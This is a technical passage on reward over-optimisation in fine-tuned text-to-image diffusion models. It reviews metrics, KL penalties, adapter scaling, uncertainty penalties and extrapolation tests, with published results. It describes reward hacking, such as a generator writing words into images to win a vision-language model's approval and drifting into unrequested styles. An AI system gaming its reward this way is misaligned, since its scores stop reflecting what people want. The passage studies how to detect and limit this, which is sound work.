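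A checklist is more specific. Ban and colleagues had a language model break each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, which a vision-language model answered for each image. For "a red fox asleep on a green sofa", the questions might include whether there is a fox and whether the sofa is green. The score is the share of "yes" answers, and the individual answers show what is missing from the image. However, a generator might get a "yes" from the vision-language model by writing a word into the picture, as Black and colleagues' generator did above its turtles.

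Diversity measures compare images with each other. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's responses to two images at five depths in the network. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) uses it alongside DreamSim, whose network was tuned to match human judgements of similarity. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), the DreamSim measure is the average squared distance between pairs of images from the same prompt, with 40 images per prompt, averaged over 40 prompts. This requires 1,600 images in total and 780 comparisons per prompt.

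The distance between images is worth calculating both within one prompt and across all prompts, as *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* does with LPIPS. If only the distance within prompts falls, the generator is probably repeating one image for each prompt, such as the same wolf for "wolf" and the same butterfly for "butterfly". If both distances fall, the wolf and the butterfly have started to look alike, and semantic collapse may be near.

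An average distance can miss a collapse onto a few images. The Vendi score avoids this by estimating how many distinct images a set effectively contains. The program puts the similarities between all n images into a table, divides it by n and finds its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

and it runs from 1, when all the images are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common.

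Suppose one generator produces 20 copies each of two wolf images that have a cosine distance of 1 between them. The average distance over all 780 pairs is 400/780, or 0.51. Another generator produces 40 different wolf images, with each pair 0.51 apart. The average distance is the same, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first generator and 12.5 for the second.

Diversity scores also depend on what the program compares. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that when DDPO trained a model on aesthetic quality, the Vendi score fell from 10.3 to 4.6 based on CLIP embeddings, and from 2.8 to 1.5 based on raw pixels. A score after training is hard to interpret without the base model's score on the same measure. A higher score isn't always better, since random noise also makes images differ. Clark and colleagues tried rewarding LPIPS distance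 between images, which increased the differences but lowered the aesthetic score and led to overly stylised pictures.

An engineer can't tell from a high proxy score how much variety a generator has lost, and so has to measure variety directly. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) compares two reinforcement learning methods on the aesthetic task. For all four animals shown, the standard method, PPO, had the least variety, while LOOP, which draws several images per prompt, reached a higher reward with more variety.

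### A table of signs

All of these measures are most informative as a comparison with the base model on the same prompts.

| Sign | A measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Style drift | A vision-language model compares steered and base images, for example for photorealism | Any change that nobody thought to ask about |
| Oversaturation | Average colour saturation of the pixels | Wrong colours of normal strength, and prompts that call for vivid colour |
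| Malformed objects | Share of images flagged by ArtifactReward or by people | ArtifactReward ranked the flawed image higher in 39 of 202 pairs |
| Semantic collapse | Share of checklist questions answered with "yes" | Unrequested additions, and lettering that misleads the model |
| Diversity collapse | Vendi score, or average distance between images for one prompt | Poor quality, because noise and errors also make images differ |

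Saturation can be measured without a learned model. A pixel's saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest of its red, green and blue values, divided by the largest. A pixel with values of 200, 150 and 100 has a saturation of 0.5.

Style drift is harder to judge from a single image than garbled text, which is wrong in itself. Ban and colleagues therefore check each image on its own for garbled text, but compare it with one from the frozen base model to check for excessive photorealism. They present each pair in both orders because a vision-language model may favour whichever image comes first.

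### A new style or a hacked score?

Any measure in the table can change without anything being wrong. Ban and colleagues count a drift in style as a fault only where it conflicts with the prompt, such as more photorealism when the user asked for a cartoon. They regard adding a woman or some flowers as a legitimate creative choice when the prompt asks for a country road in an Impressionist style.

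It isn't always obvious how much freedom a prompt leaves. Ban and colleagues used a language model to label prompts as strict, neutral or open, and two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's on 77.8% of the prompts, or 89.5% when the only choice was strict or not strict.

The prompt "wolf" specifies no style, so DDPO's drawings don't conflict with it. They are a case of reward hacking if people don't value what changed. Editing the images can help to isolate which change raised the score. Suppose steering has raised the average score by 0.7 and made the images more saturated. The engineer reduces their saturation to the base model's level and scores them again. If the score drops by 0.5, most of the gain depended on colour. People can then compare the edited and unedited versions. If they prefer the more vivid version,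 the extra colour is an improvement. Otherwise, the predictor was rewarding something they don't value.

A slight blur does the same for fine texture. Editing can itself change a predictor's score, so the engineer should make an equally large edit to some base images and see how much their scores change.

In Black and colleagues' runs with a vision-language model, the base model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", but after training the images followed such prompts much better. Nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. The researchers suggest that the base model may have learned from illustrations of animals doing such things, or that the vision-language model may recognise simple cartoons more easily. On either explanation, a viewer can see that the dolphin is on the bike, whereas the lettering in the turtle images raised the reward even though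 the number of animals was still wrong.

The cartoon style is still a loss for somebody who wanted a photograph. Adding "a photo of" to the prompt quickly shows how serious the loss is. If the steered generator then produces a photographic dolphin on a bike, training has only changed the default style, and the user can change it back. If it produces another cartoon, the user can no longer get a photograph by asking for one, just as Clark and colleagues' generator produced elaborate pictures for people who wanted a simple drawing.

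## Limiting how far the generator moves

The quickest remedy for overshoot is to go back to an earlier version of the generator. Early stopping means saving the weights at intervals and keeping the last version before the images deteriorate. Black and colleagues chose that version by eye. Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped training on the aesthetic score at the seventh epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training prompts).

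Early stopping leaves the training itself unchanged, so the main extra work is inspecting images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that it scales badly because somebody has to keep looking at them. A rule could replace some of this inspection. For example, the engineer could run a prompt checklist on every saved version and stop training once the share of "yes" answers has been clearly below the base model's for two saves in a row.

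The score lost by stopping early is harder to determine. The AlignProp paper reports an average of 8.94 on the training animals after 100 epochs. Unless the paper counts epochs inconsistently, that figure isn't for the version from the seventh epoch.

A single stopping point also applies to every prompt. If images of wolves look best after five epochs and images of butterflies after nine, stopping at seven is too late for the wolves and too early for the butterflies.

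### Penalising distance during training

With a KL penalty, a change to the generator has to raise the score by more than the penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalised optimum derived earlier depends on the KL divergence between two distributions of images. For a diffusion model nobody can calculate this directly, because countless sequences of noisy pictures can end in the same image. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, therefore penalise the divergence between whole sequences, which splits into two parts:

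KL(sequences) = KL(images) + average KL(sequences that end in the same image)

Neither part can be negative, so the penalty is at least as large as intended. It is larger when training changes the intermediate pictures without changing the final ones.

The name PRDP stands for Proximal Reward Difference Prediction. At the optimum, any two sequences a and b for the same prompt satisfy

ln[p(a) / p₀(a)] − ln[p(b) / p₀(b)] = (s_a − s_b) / β

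where s_a and s_b are the scores of the finished images. Taking the difference removes the unknown total Z. Training then adjusts the generator to bring the left side close to the right, by least squares. If two wolves score 6.5 and 6.0 and β is 0.5, the right side is 1. The target is for the better wolf to become e, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to the other as it was in the base model.

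Deng and colleagues tested three values of β on the LAION score. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the 45 animal prompts, with 128,000 scored images in each run, and compared the results with DDPO, which had no penalty. HPSv2 and PickScore, which also take the prompt into account, served as outside checks. The supplement to *PRDP* gives these averages over 64 images per animal:

| Generator | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
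|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.49 | 0.2836 | 0.2155 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.2629 | 0.1989 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2647 | 0.2038 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2794 | 0.2199 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2841 | 0.2212 |

Training with DDPO and training with the weakest penalty both ended in similar images for every animal. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, DDPO never reached a very high aesthetic score, which left open whether reinforcement learning also over-optimises this predictor. These results show that it does, and badly, if it runs for long enough.

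Raising β to 10 lost 2.25 of the 4.21 points gained in aesthetic score, but kept PickScore and HPSv2 at or slightly above the base model's level. At β = 1, an engineer who relied on PickScore would accept the generator as better than the base model, while one who relied on HPSv2 would reject it. HPSv2 could also stay unchanged if prettier pictures offset some loss of content.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

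The values of β in the table don't carry over to other methods, because the published code averages over the 50 denoising steps where the formula sums over them. The strictest setting, a β of 10, therefore corresponds to at most 0.2 in the formula. Even 0.2 is quite permissive. If one image scores a point higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities still grows by a factor of about 150.

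The right β also depends on the scale of the score. For training on HPSv2, Deng and colleagues used a β of 0.00003 in small runs, about 330,000 times smaller than the β of 10 for the aesthetic score. Gains in HPSv2 were only about 70 times smaller than gains in the aesthetic score, so the penalty was roughly 5,000 times weaker relative to the score. Their HPSv2 results are therefore little evidence for or against KL penalties.

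A more portable method is to decide first how many nats of divergence to allow. If the base model's scores for a prompt are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the optimum lies K nats away when

β = σ / √(2K)

and the average score rises by σ√(2K). For the wolves, σ was about 0.2. Allowing 2 nats gives β = 0.1 and an expected gain of 0.4 points. This is only a starting value, because training may stop short of the optimum and the penalty applies to whole sequences. But it does show how large the gains in the table are. If the other animals vary as little as the wolves, even the 1.96 points at β = 10 amount to nearly ten standard deviations.

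Deng and colleagues found both DDPO and their own method unstable without clipping, which limits how far the generator moves in each round of training but not how far it moves in total. Even with clipping, DDPO failed when they trained it on more than 100,000 prompts, and its HPSv2 score fell below the base model's. They attribute the failure to having too few images per prompt for a reliable average. A falling proxy score is a sign of unstable training rather than overshoot, and a stricter KL penalty may not help.

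### Scaling the adapter down

If the training went into a LoRA adapter, the engineer can weaken its effect afterwards. Each adapted layer then computes

Wx + s · BAx

where s = 0 restores the base model and s = 1 gives the fully steered generator. Clark and colleagues found that scaling the adapter down worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping. They judged this by training on HPSv2 and testing on the closely related PickScore, so the ranking of the three controls could be different on a check with other blind spots.

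However it ranks against other methods, scaling has a large practical advantage because one training run covers every strength, whereas the PRDP experiment needed a separate run for each value of β. The engineer can train until the overshoot is obvious, generate the same prompts from the same starting noise at s = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and choose from the results. Different prompts can use different values of s. The multiplier s should be applied to the product BA, since halving both A and B leaves only a quarter of the change.

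The images at s = 0.5 may not resemble those from halfway through training, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. But experiments with mixing adapters are encouraging, and scaling an adapter is the same as mixing it with one that is all zeros. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained one adapter on the aesthetic score and another on how well an image compresses, then averaged their weights. An equal mixture gave the highest combined reward.

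However, a smaller s weakens everything the adapter learned. If training improved the lighting but also introduced a garish texture, halving s roughly halves both effects.

### Setting limits during sampling

Steering during sampling does not change the weights, so the engineer can set a different limit for each image. In best-of-n sampling, the limit is n. By the earlier formula, best-of-four sampling is 0.64 nats from the base model, whichever predictor scores the images.

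A sampler can also select at every denoising step. The penalised optimum for a single step has the same form as for a finished image. It multiplies the base model's probability for the next picture by exp(Q/α), where Q is an estimate of the final score and α plays the role of β. To approximate this, the sampler draws several candidates for the next picture, predicts the finished image from each, scores the predictions and picks a candidate based on the scores. Kang and colleagues use the same estimate of Q for training. They take it from work by Xiner Li and colleagues on soft value-based decoding, which steers the base model during sampling.

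Selection at every step can move the images much further from the base model than best-of-n does for a similar amount of computation. Keeping the best of four candidates adds 0.64 nats of divergence at each step, or 32 nats over 50 steps. The finished images may diverge less, because this figure covers whole sequences of steps, but the upper limit is fifty times that for the best of four finished images. Selecting at only ten of the steps would lower it to 6.4 nats. Early steps mainly settle the content and late ones the detail, so the choice of steps also limits what kind of change is possible.

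Guidance has a comparable setting, the size of the nudge. When the sampler adds random noise with variance σ² at a step, shifting the next picture by a distance δ adds δ²/(2σ²) nats to the divergence, so doubling every nudge quadruples it.

### The same score by different routes

In the PRDP experiment, the generator with β = 10 matched its prompts much better than the DDPO generator did, but its score was much lower. DDPO might have matched prompts just as well if Deng and colleagues had stopped it at a score of 7.45. One has to compare generators at the same score to find out whether a method improves the images or merely keeps the score lower.

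Zhang and colleagues did this with a method of their own, TDPO-R. It modifies DDPO, which credits every denoising step with the score of the finished image:

1. A small additional network, the critic, learns to predict the final score from each noisy picture.
2. Each step's reward is the final score minus the critic's prediction.
3. The program updates the generator separately for each denoising step, 100 times per epoch instead of twice.
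4. Every ten epochs, it resets the critic's active neurons, meaning those that produce any output, to random starting values.

The last step came from the unexpected finding that resetting the critic's inactive neurons made overoptimisation worse, while resetting the active ones reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the active neurons overfit to early training and the inactive ones restrain the critic. This is plausible, but their experiments provide stronger evidence for the effect than for this explanation.

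The comparison used images with aesthetic scores of 7 ± 0.1 from each trained generator, all made with the same random seed. For the animals used in training, AlignProp produced images in a single painting style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". TDPO-R produced both paintings and photographs, with more varied backgrounds.

Zhang and colleagues also tried four prompts outside the training set: "A green colored rabbit", "Four wolves in the park", "A cat and a dog" and "A dog on the moon". They judged that their images followed the requested colour, number, combination and place better than those of AlignProp and DDPO. This is weak evidence on its own, because they designed the method and assessed only a few pictures from one seed. Lamba and colleagues mention higher ratings from people in their survey, but the original paper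 relies on sample pictures and other reward models.

The reward models give broader support. Zhang and colleagues plotted the training score against an outside score throughout each run, which lets readers compare methods at any given training score. When trained on the aesthetic score and checked with ImageReward, TDPO-R stayed ahead of DDPO and AlignProp, including on eight animals absent from training. It also beat the same method with a KL penalty in place of the resets. The paper's list of settings omits the penalty's strength, so a better-tuned penalty might have closed the gap.

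A comparison between two versions of DDPO is perhaps more telling. They used the same predictor, prompts and algorithm, and differed only in learning rate and the number of weight updates per epoch (two or 100). The version with more frequent updates learned faster but overoptimised more at the same training score, so the difference must have come from how the generator reached that score.

The predictor can give very different images the same score. An embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers can vary in 767 independent ways, and fixing its score removes only one of them. A sharp photograph of a wolf and a decorative pattern with no wolf in it can therefore lie at exactly the same angle to the weights and score the same.

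### The soft Q-function method

Kang and colleagues published a more recent attempt to find a better route in December 2025. Their method, Soft Q-based Diffusion Finetuning (SQDF), estimates how good the finished image will be from a noisy picture partway through. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the expected reward after a particular action. The soft version also accounts for the KL penalties still to come. One update works as follows:

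1. The program takes a noisy picture from a store of earlier ones, and the generator denoises it by one step.
2. A consistency model, which learns to jump from a noisy picture to a finished one, predicts the final image.
3. The predictor scores the prediction, and the gradient of the score passes back to that single denoising step.
4. The update raises γᵗ⁻¹ · score − α · KL, where t counts down from 50 at the first step to 1 at the last.

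With γ = 0.9, the score has its full weight at the last step but only 0.6% of it at the first. The KL penalty isn't discounted, so it dominates the early steps. Kang and colleagues justify the discount partly by saying that early steps have little influence on the final image. This seems to conflict with Prabhudesai and colleagues' finding that early steps mainly affect content. The discount seems more likely to work by keeping the content close to the base model's while the later steps change the appearance. When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but variety and agreement with the prompt dropped significantly.

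The paper compared SQDF with versions of DDPO and DRaFT that also had KL penalties. For each method, it varied α and plotted the aesthetic score against measures of alignment (ImageReward and similar scores) and diversity (LPIPS and DreamSim distances). On such a plot, a generator is Pareto optimal if no other does at least as well on both axes and better on one. Most of the Pareto-optimal generators came from SQDF.

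By the same test, the PRDP results give no reason to choose DDPO or the base model. PRDP beats DDPO on all three measures at β = 0.1, and beats the base model on all three at β = 10. Among the three PRDP settings, however, a higher aesthetic score always comes with lower HPSv2 and PickScore values, so the plot doesn't show which setting is best.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues limited the number of queries to the LAION predictor. The table shows three of the methods, all with a KL penalty. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, trained the generator directly on the predictor's scores. SQDF and SEIKO trained it on a substitute predictor that learned from those scores. SEIKO is an earlier method that passes the gradient back through sampling.

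| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS distance | DreamSim distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SQDF's images matched their prompts far better and were about twice as diverse, as measured by DreamSim. The gap in ImageReward is several times the variation between each method's three training runs. PPO's images lost most of their agreement with the prompts at a much lower aesthetic score, so a KL penalty alone did not prevent that loss.

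Comparisons at unequal scores remain easy to misread. Removing the store of earlier pictures raised SQDF's aesthetic score from 7.87 to 8.06 and lowered the DreamSim distance from 0.58 to 0.56. Kang and colleagues credit the store with preserving diversity, but a little more optimisation would likewise raise the score and lower the distance. SQDF is also slow. Each update on the aesthetic score took about 62 seconds on two consumer graphics cards, so their 2,000 updates would take about 34 hours.

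### Distance without direction

Early stopping, KL penalties and adapter scaling all determine how far the generator moves from the base model, but none of them uses information about which changes people value. In the invented example with dramatic lighting and 400 other features, the score's weights fix the direction in which the average picture moves. Early stopping halts steepest ascent at a point along that line, a KL penalty selects a point on it, and scaling the whole shift moves the picture back along it. In this example, all three controls can therefore produce exactly the same set of generators.

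Suppose now that each of the 400 small changes lowers preference by 0.01 for every 0.1 that its feature shifts. The table shows how much average preference changes under each penalty, and how much it would have changed if only the lighting had shifted by the same amount.

| β | Average drama | Shift in each other feature | Change in preference | Change from lighting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.025 | +0.75 | +1.75 |
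| 4 | 2 | 0.05 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | +4 |
| 1.33 | 4 | 0.15 | −3 | +3 |

The best penalty gains 1 point, although better lighting could have gained 4. A stricter penalty reduces both the harm and the improvement, and no setting reduces only the harm. Training doesn't move real networks in straight lines, which is why TDPO-R and SQDF can do better than other methods at the same score. But both still rely on the predictor for direction, so they would optimise for any preference it had learned wrongly.

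Staying close to the base model can also preserve its faults. Suppose the base model draws hands correctly in one picture out of 20. A generator that always draws them correctly, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3 nats, from the base model. So does one that always adds an ugly texture found in one base picture out of 20. A KL penalty deducts the same amount for both because, unlike a penalty for the predictor's uncertainty, it doesn't depend on the labels. A KL penalty strict enough to keep the texture out may therefore also prevent the generator from learning to draw hands correctly.

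## Testing whether the direction holds beyond the labelled examples

A KL penalty does not use the labels, so an engineer who applies one still has to test whether the steering direction is good beyond the labelled examples. A generator can go beyond the labelled examples in three ways. Suppose the engineer has steered it on pictures of wolves and other animals. A user may then ask for something that was not among the training prompts, such as a toaster. The generator may also make a wolf that scores higher than any picture the raters saw, or one in a style that no rated picture resembles, whatever its score.

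Each case needs its own test, because success in one is poor evidence about the others. The toaster image may look much like photographs that hundreds of people rated, even though its prompt is new, while the wolf image may look unlike any labelled image, even though its prompt is familiar.

### New prompts

Researchers usually test new prompts, since they only have to type them. After training on 45 animals, Black and colleagues found that scores also rose for 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as a chair and a coffee cup. They also trained a generator to follow prompts about animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes, and found that it improved on new activities too, such as "a duck taking an exam".

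Clark and colleagues trained a generator on the same 45 animals with HPSv2 as the reward, and the style it learned also appeared in pictures of other subjects. They then measured transfer between two large sets of prompts. They trained one generator on prompts from HPSv2's dataset and another on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a web app where users generate and compare images. Both used the DRaFT-LV method with HPSv2 as the reward. The table shows how much each generator's HPSv2 score exceeded the base model's on test prompts from HPSv2's dataset.

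| Test prompts | Gain, trained on HPSv2's prompts | Gain, trained on Pick-a-Pic prompts | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 0.083 | 0.068 | 83% |
| Concept art | 0.089 | 0.071 | 80% |
| Paintings | 0.089 | 0.074 | 83% |
| Photographs | 0.075 | 0.048 | 64% |

Averaged over the four groups, the generator kept 78% of the gain when trained on different prompts, but only 21% when trained with PickScore as the reward. So what it learned depended much more on the predictor than on the prompts.

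Good transfer between prompts is to be expected because the generator uses the same weights for all of them. Training that adds brush strokes to pictures of wolves will probably also add them to pictures of toasters. If training moves every embedding by the same small vector δ, the score of a linear predictor with weights w rises by about w·δ for every picture, whether or not people like brush strokes.

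The transfer of a style to unseen prompts is not evidence that people prefer it. Suppose a generator were steered on 45 animals using a predictor that recognises winter scenes. It would put snow around the wolves, and quite likely around toasters too, so the winter score would rise on unseen prompts whether or not people preferred snow. An engineer could run this as a control. If the winter score transfers as well as the aesthetic score does, the transfer only reflects how the generator works.

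Transfer can even be a fault. The generator that Clark and colleagues trained on three rewards drew elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple one, which they call over-generalisation. The same generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the base model did so less than half the time. This is better evidence of an improvement than the transfer of a style, because viewers can check whether a picture shows a raccoon washing dishes, whatever their taste.

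### Scores above the labels

An engineer can imitate the unknown by hiding some of the labels. Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, developed a test of this kind. They applied it to the body shapes of two simulated robots, to superconductors, and to the weights of a network that controls a third robot. It works as follows:

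1. Set a threshold and hide every example whose reward lies above it.
2. Train a diffusion model on the rest, with the reward as an input, so that it can generate a design for any requested reward.
3. Request rewards from the hidden range.
4. Train a separate predictor on both the visible and the hidden examples. Use it to choose the best version of the diffusion model and its 128 most promising designs.
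5. Score those designs with the real objective.

The real objective for the robots is a simulation that anyone can run, but the superconductors have no such simulation, so Beckham and colleagues used a model trained on the full data instead. Rewards in the table are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the full data and 1 is the highest. The last column gives the average reward of the best designs from six runs, one from each run.

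| Problem | Examples used for training | Best training example | Best generated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, body | 10,004 of 25,009 | 0.565 | 0.954 |
| D'Kitty robot, body | 10,004 of 25,009 | 0.884 | 0.972 |
| Superconductor | 17,014 of 21,263 | 0.400 | 0.645 |
| Hopper robot, controller | 1,600 of 3,200 | 0.272 | 0.143 |

The first two rows are evidence of extrapolation. The generated robots did better in simulation than any robot the diffusion model was trained on, although none beat the best in the full data. But these are the best of 128 selected designs, so a typical design may have done much worse. The predictor used to select them was also trained on the hidden examples, so the selection used some knowledge of the high-reward region. The method probably failed on Hopper because there were only 1,600 training examples, each consisting of 5,126 numbers.

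Beckham and colleagues also list earlier results from methods that used the same training examples but no hidden ones for selection. Plain gradient ascent on a learned predictor scored 0.293 for the Ant robot, far below the best training example. It also fell slightly short for D'Kitty (0.874), but it beat the best training example for the superconductor (0.518). The difference in selection makes these results hard to compare directly with the diffusion model's, but they show that raising a predictor's score doesn't guarantee a design better than those already labelled.

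The same experiments also tested which easily computed measures go with a high real reward. A measure called agreement had the strongest relationship in three of seven comparisons, while the average reward predicted by the separate model had the strongest in only one. Agreement is the average squared difference between the reward requested and the reward predicted for the resulting design, so predictions far above the request count as errors, just like those far below. For an aesthetic generator, this suggests that an engineer who requests a 7 and gets images with a predicted 9 should be suspicious of the higher score.

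### Hiding photographs by score

The AVA photographs suit a test like this because each has about 210 votes. SAC is less suitable because most of its top labels are single votes. Hiding the pictures with those labels would select for votes that were high by chance, so even a perfect predictor would seem to score the hidden pictures too low.

Some of this problem remains with AVA if the engineer hides photographs by their ratings. Removing everything above 6.5 removes a good photograph with generous voters but keeps an equally good one with harsh voters, which makes the fitted line too shallow. It is better to hide photographs by predicted score:

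1. Fit the predictor to all the photographs.
2. Hide the 15,000 with the highest predicted scores, and fit it again to the rest.
3. Divide the hidden photographs into bands by their new predicted score, and compare the average prediction in each band with the average human rating.

If the ratings rise with the predictions, the direction holds for these photographs. If the ratings level off while the predictions keep rising, preference has started to diverge from this direction, as in the lighting example. The engineer should also hold out 15,000 photographs with middling scores and repeat the comparison, because any predictor does somewhat worse on photographs it was not fitted to.

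A predictor could rank every held-out photograph correctly and still give a high score to a texture that no photographer would produce. This is possible because photographers took those pictures to please other people, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever raises the score. Testing for this error requires people to judge steered images.

### What happens when the target rises

A generator that takes the desired reward as an input offers an obvious way past the labels, which is to request a higher number. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens then. The method fits a predictor to labelled examples, uses its scores to label the generator's training data, and trains the generator on the results. For a target a, the quantity of interest is the shortfall:

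shortfall(a) = a − average true reward of the generated images

Yuan and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most the sum of three errors, which come from learning the reward wrongly, generating the wrong mixture of realistic images, and generating unrealistic images. The second error also depends on the distribution shift, which is how far the images needed to meet the target lie from those in the data. Up to a certain value of the target a, the data cover the generated images well enough for this error to grow only in proportion to a. The proof doesn't guarantee this for higher targets.

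A small example shows why the signal and the shift grow together. Suppose ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that 40% of their variance comes from the quality of the image and the rest from the luck of the vote. Images with a rating of a then have an average quality of

5.5 + 0.4 · (a − 5.5)

| Rating requested | Average quality | Shortfall | KL from the labelled images (nats) |
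|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 7.5 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 9.5 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 1.48 |

Raising the requested score from 7.5 to 9.5 doubles the gain in quality, from 0.8 to 1.6 points, but multiplies the divergence by 3.6. The generator has to make images that are rarer in the data, so both it and the predictor have fewer examples to learn from.

Images can keep improving while the shortfall grows. Here the shortfall grows by 0.6 for each extra point requested, so quality still rises by 0.4. Quality falls only when the shortfall grows by more than one point for each extra point requested. An upper limit on the shortfall isn't enough to find the target where this starts, so the engineer has to request several values and measure the results.

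The difficulty remains when the generator is trained directly on examples and their rewards, without a separate predictor. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) proves a similar result for this case. Its limit on the shortfall depends on a coefficient for distribution shift, because the examples were collected without regard to the target.

### Can a requested reward exceed the labels?

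There is some disagreement about whether such generators can do better than their data. In *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that these generators aren't meant to exceed the requested reward, which is roughly the highest in the data, and favour training the generator to maximise a predictor's score instead.

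One study compared generators trained to maximise a predictor with generators that take the reward as an input, using DNA sequences that regulate genes and RNA sequences that affect how much protein a cell makes. The study set aside part of the data to train an evaluation model. It then withheld the top 5% of the remaining DNA sequences and the top 40% of the remaining RNA sequences, and gave every method the rest. The evaluation model scored sequences from the generators trained to maximise a predictor higher than those from the generators that took the reward as an input.

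The different requests may explain why this result seems to conflict with Beckham and colleagues' results on robots. Beckham and colleagues requested rewards from the hidden range, while Uehara and colleagues requested the top 5% of the visible rewards, which did little to push their generators further. The result therefore doesn't show how those generators would have responded to a request for higher rewards. No one measured the new sequences in cells, either. Another learned model scored them, though it was trained on different data from the predictor.

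### Steering harder than in training

An engineer can also go further without requesting a higher reward or training again, by exaggerating the change that training has already made. If p₀ is the base model's distribution and p₁ the steered generator's, then the exaggerated distribution is

p_w(x) = p₀(x) · (p₁(x) / p₀(x))^w / Z

When w = 0, p_w is the base model p₀, and when w = 1, it is the steered generator p₁. When w = 2, the ratio p₁/p₀ is squared for every image, up to the constant Z. If training reached the optimum under a KL penalty β, then p₁/p₀ is proportional to exp(s(x)/β) and p_w is the optimum under a penalty of β/w, so doubling w is the same as halving the penalty.

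In the lighting example, training with β = 4 and then setting w = 2 gives the best average preference. With w = 4, which corresponds to β = 1, the whole gain disappears.

For a diffusion model, the sampler can approximate p_w by running both networks at every step and using

v₀ + w · (v₁ − v₀)

where v₀ and v₁ are the outputs of the base and steered networks. This only approximates p_w, because adding noise to a distribution and then raising it to a power doesn't give the same result as doing so in the opposite order. It also takes twice as many calls to a network. Multiplying a LoRA adapter by more than 1 is a cheaper way to go past the trained strength, but Clark and colleagues describe only multipliers below 1, so the smooth changes they saw there may not continue.

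Beckham and colleagues' diffusion models have a similar setting, which exaggerates the difference between generating with and without a requested reward. It greatly affected the real reward. When they set it too high, the designs became less varied and could be bad. They were designing robots and superconductors, but the result is a good reason to test several strengths on images too.

An exaggerated generator is useful for testing even if nobody intends to release it. One training run gives images at every strength w, from the same prompts and starting noise, so the engineer can find the strength at which people's preference peaks. If the peak is at w = 2, a generator released at w = 1 is still some way below the point where people start to like the images less. If the peak is at w = 0.8, the training has already gone too far.

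### Images unlike any that people rated

A rated wolf and an unrated pattern can have the same score, and the predictor gives no indication that one score has more support than the other. Uehara and colleagues tried to correct this with a method called BRAID. It deducts from the score s(x) an estimate g(x) of how wrong the predictor could be about image x, and trains the generator to maximise

(average of s(x) − g(x)) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

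They prove that the optimum has the same form as with a KL penalty alone, with s(x) − g(x) in place of s(x).

The KL penalty keeps the images close to what the base model can make, but it still allows realistic images of a kind that nobody rated. The uncertainty penalty is meant to keep the generator away from those as well.

Uehara and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in two ways. The simpler one, the bootstrap, fits several predictors (four for images) to random resamples of the labels and uses the lowest of their scores. The scores should differ more where labels are scarce.

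The other version calculates g from the features in the predictor's last layer. For a single feature, it reduces to

g = C · √(λz² / (S + λ))

where z is the amount of the feature in the new image, S is the sum of its squares over the labelled images, and C and λ are constants. Suppose S is 10,000 for one feature and 10 for another. With λ at 0.1, as in the image experiments, the same amount of the rarer feature receives a penalty about 31 times as large.

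This penalty doesn't rule out extrapolation. In the lighting example, the raters saw no picture with x = 3, but they saw the lighting vary, which gives some information about its effect. Uehara and colleagues' guarantee weakens with the square root of the ratio between a feature's average square in the new images and its average square in the labelled ones. With labelled images at x = 0, 1 and 2, the average square is 1.67, and at x = 3 it is 9. The ratio is 5.4, so the guarantee is about 2.3 times weaker than for images like the labelled ones. There is no guarantee for a feature that never appears in the labelled images.

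### The assumption behind the penalty

The guarantee requires g(x) to be at least as large as the predictor's error on every image the base model can produce. The generator then can't gain from an overestimate, because s(x) − g(x) never exceeds the true reward. Uehara and colleagues can construct such a g if the true reward is a function the predictor can represent.

Human taste may well fail this condition. Suppose that in the lighting example there are fifty single votes at each of x = 0, 1 and 2, each with a variance of 2. The standard error of the fitted line at x = 5 is

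√(2 · (1/150 + 16/100)) ≈ 0.58

but the line overestimates preference there by 15.3 points. Four lines fitted to resampled votes would all climb at nearly the same rate, and even the lowest would be far too high. More votes would shrink the standard error and leave the overestimate as it was. The penalty protects against having too few labels, but not against fitting a straight line to a curve.

BRAID's calculated version can also assign only a small penalty to a picture that differs greatly from every rated photograph. The last layer before the score in Uehara and colleagues' image predictor has only 16 features, and such a picture can have ordinary values for all of them.

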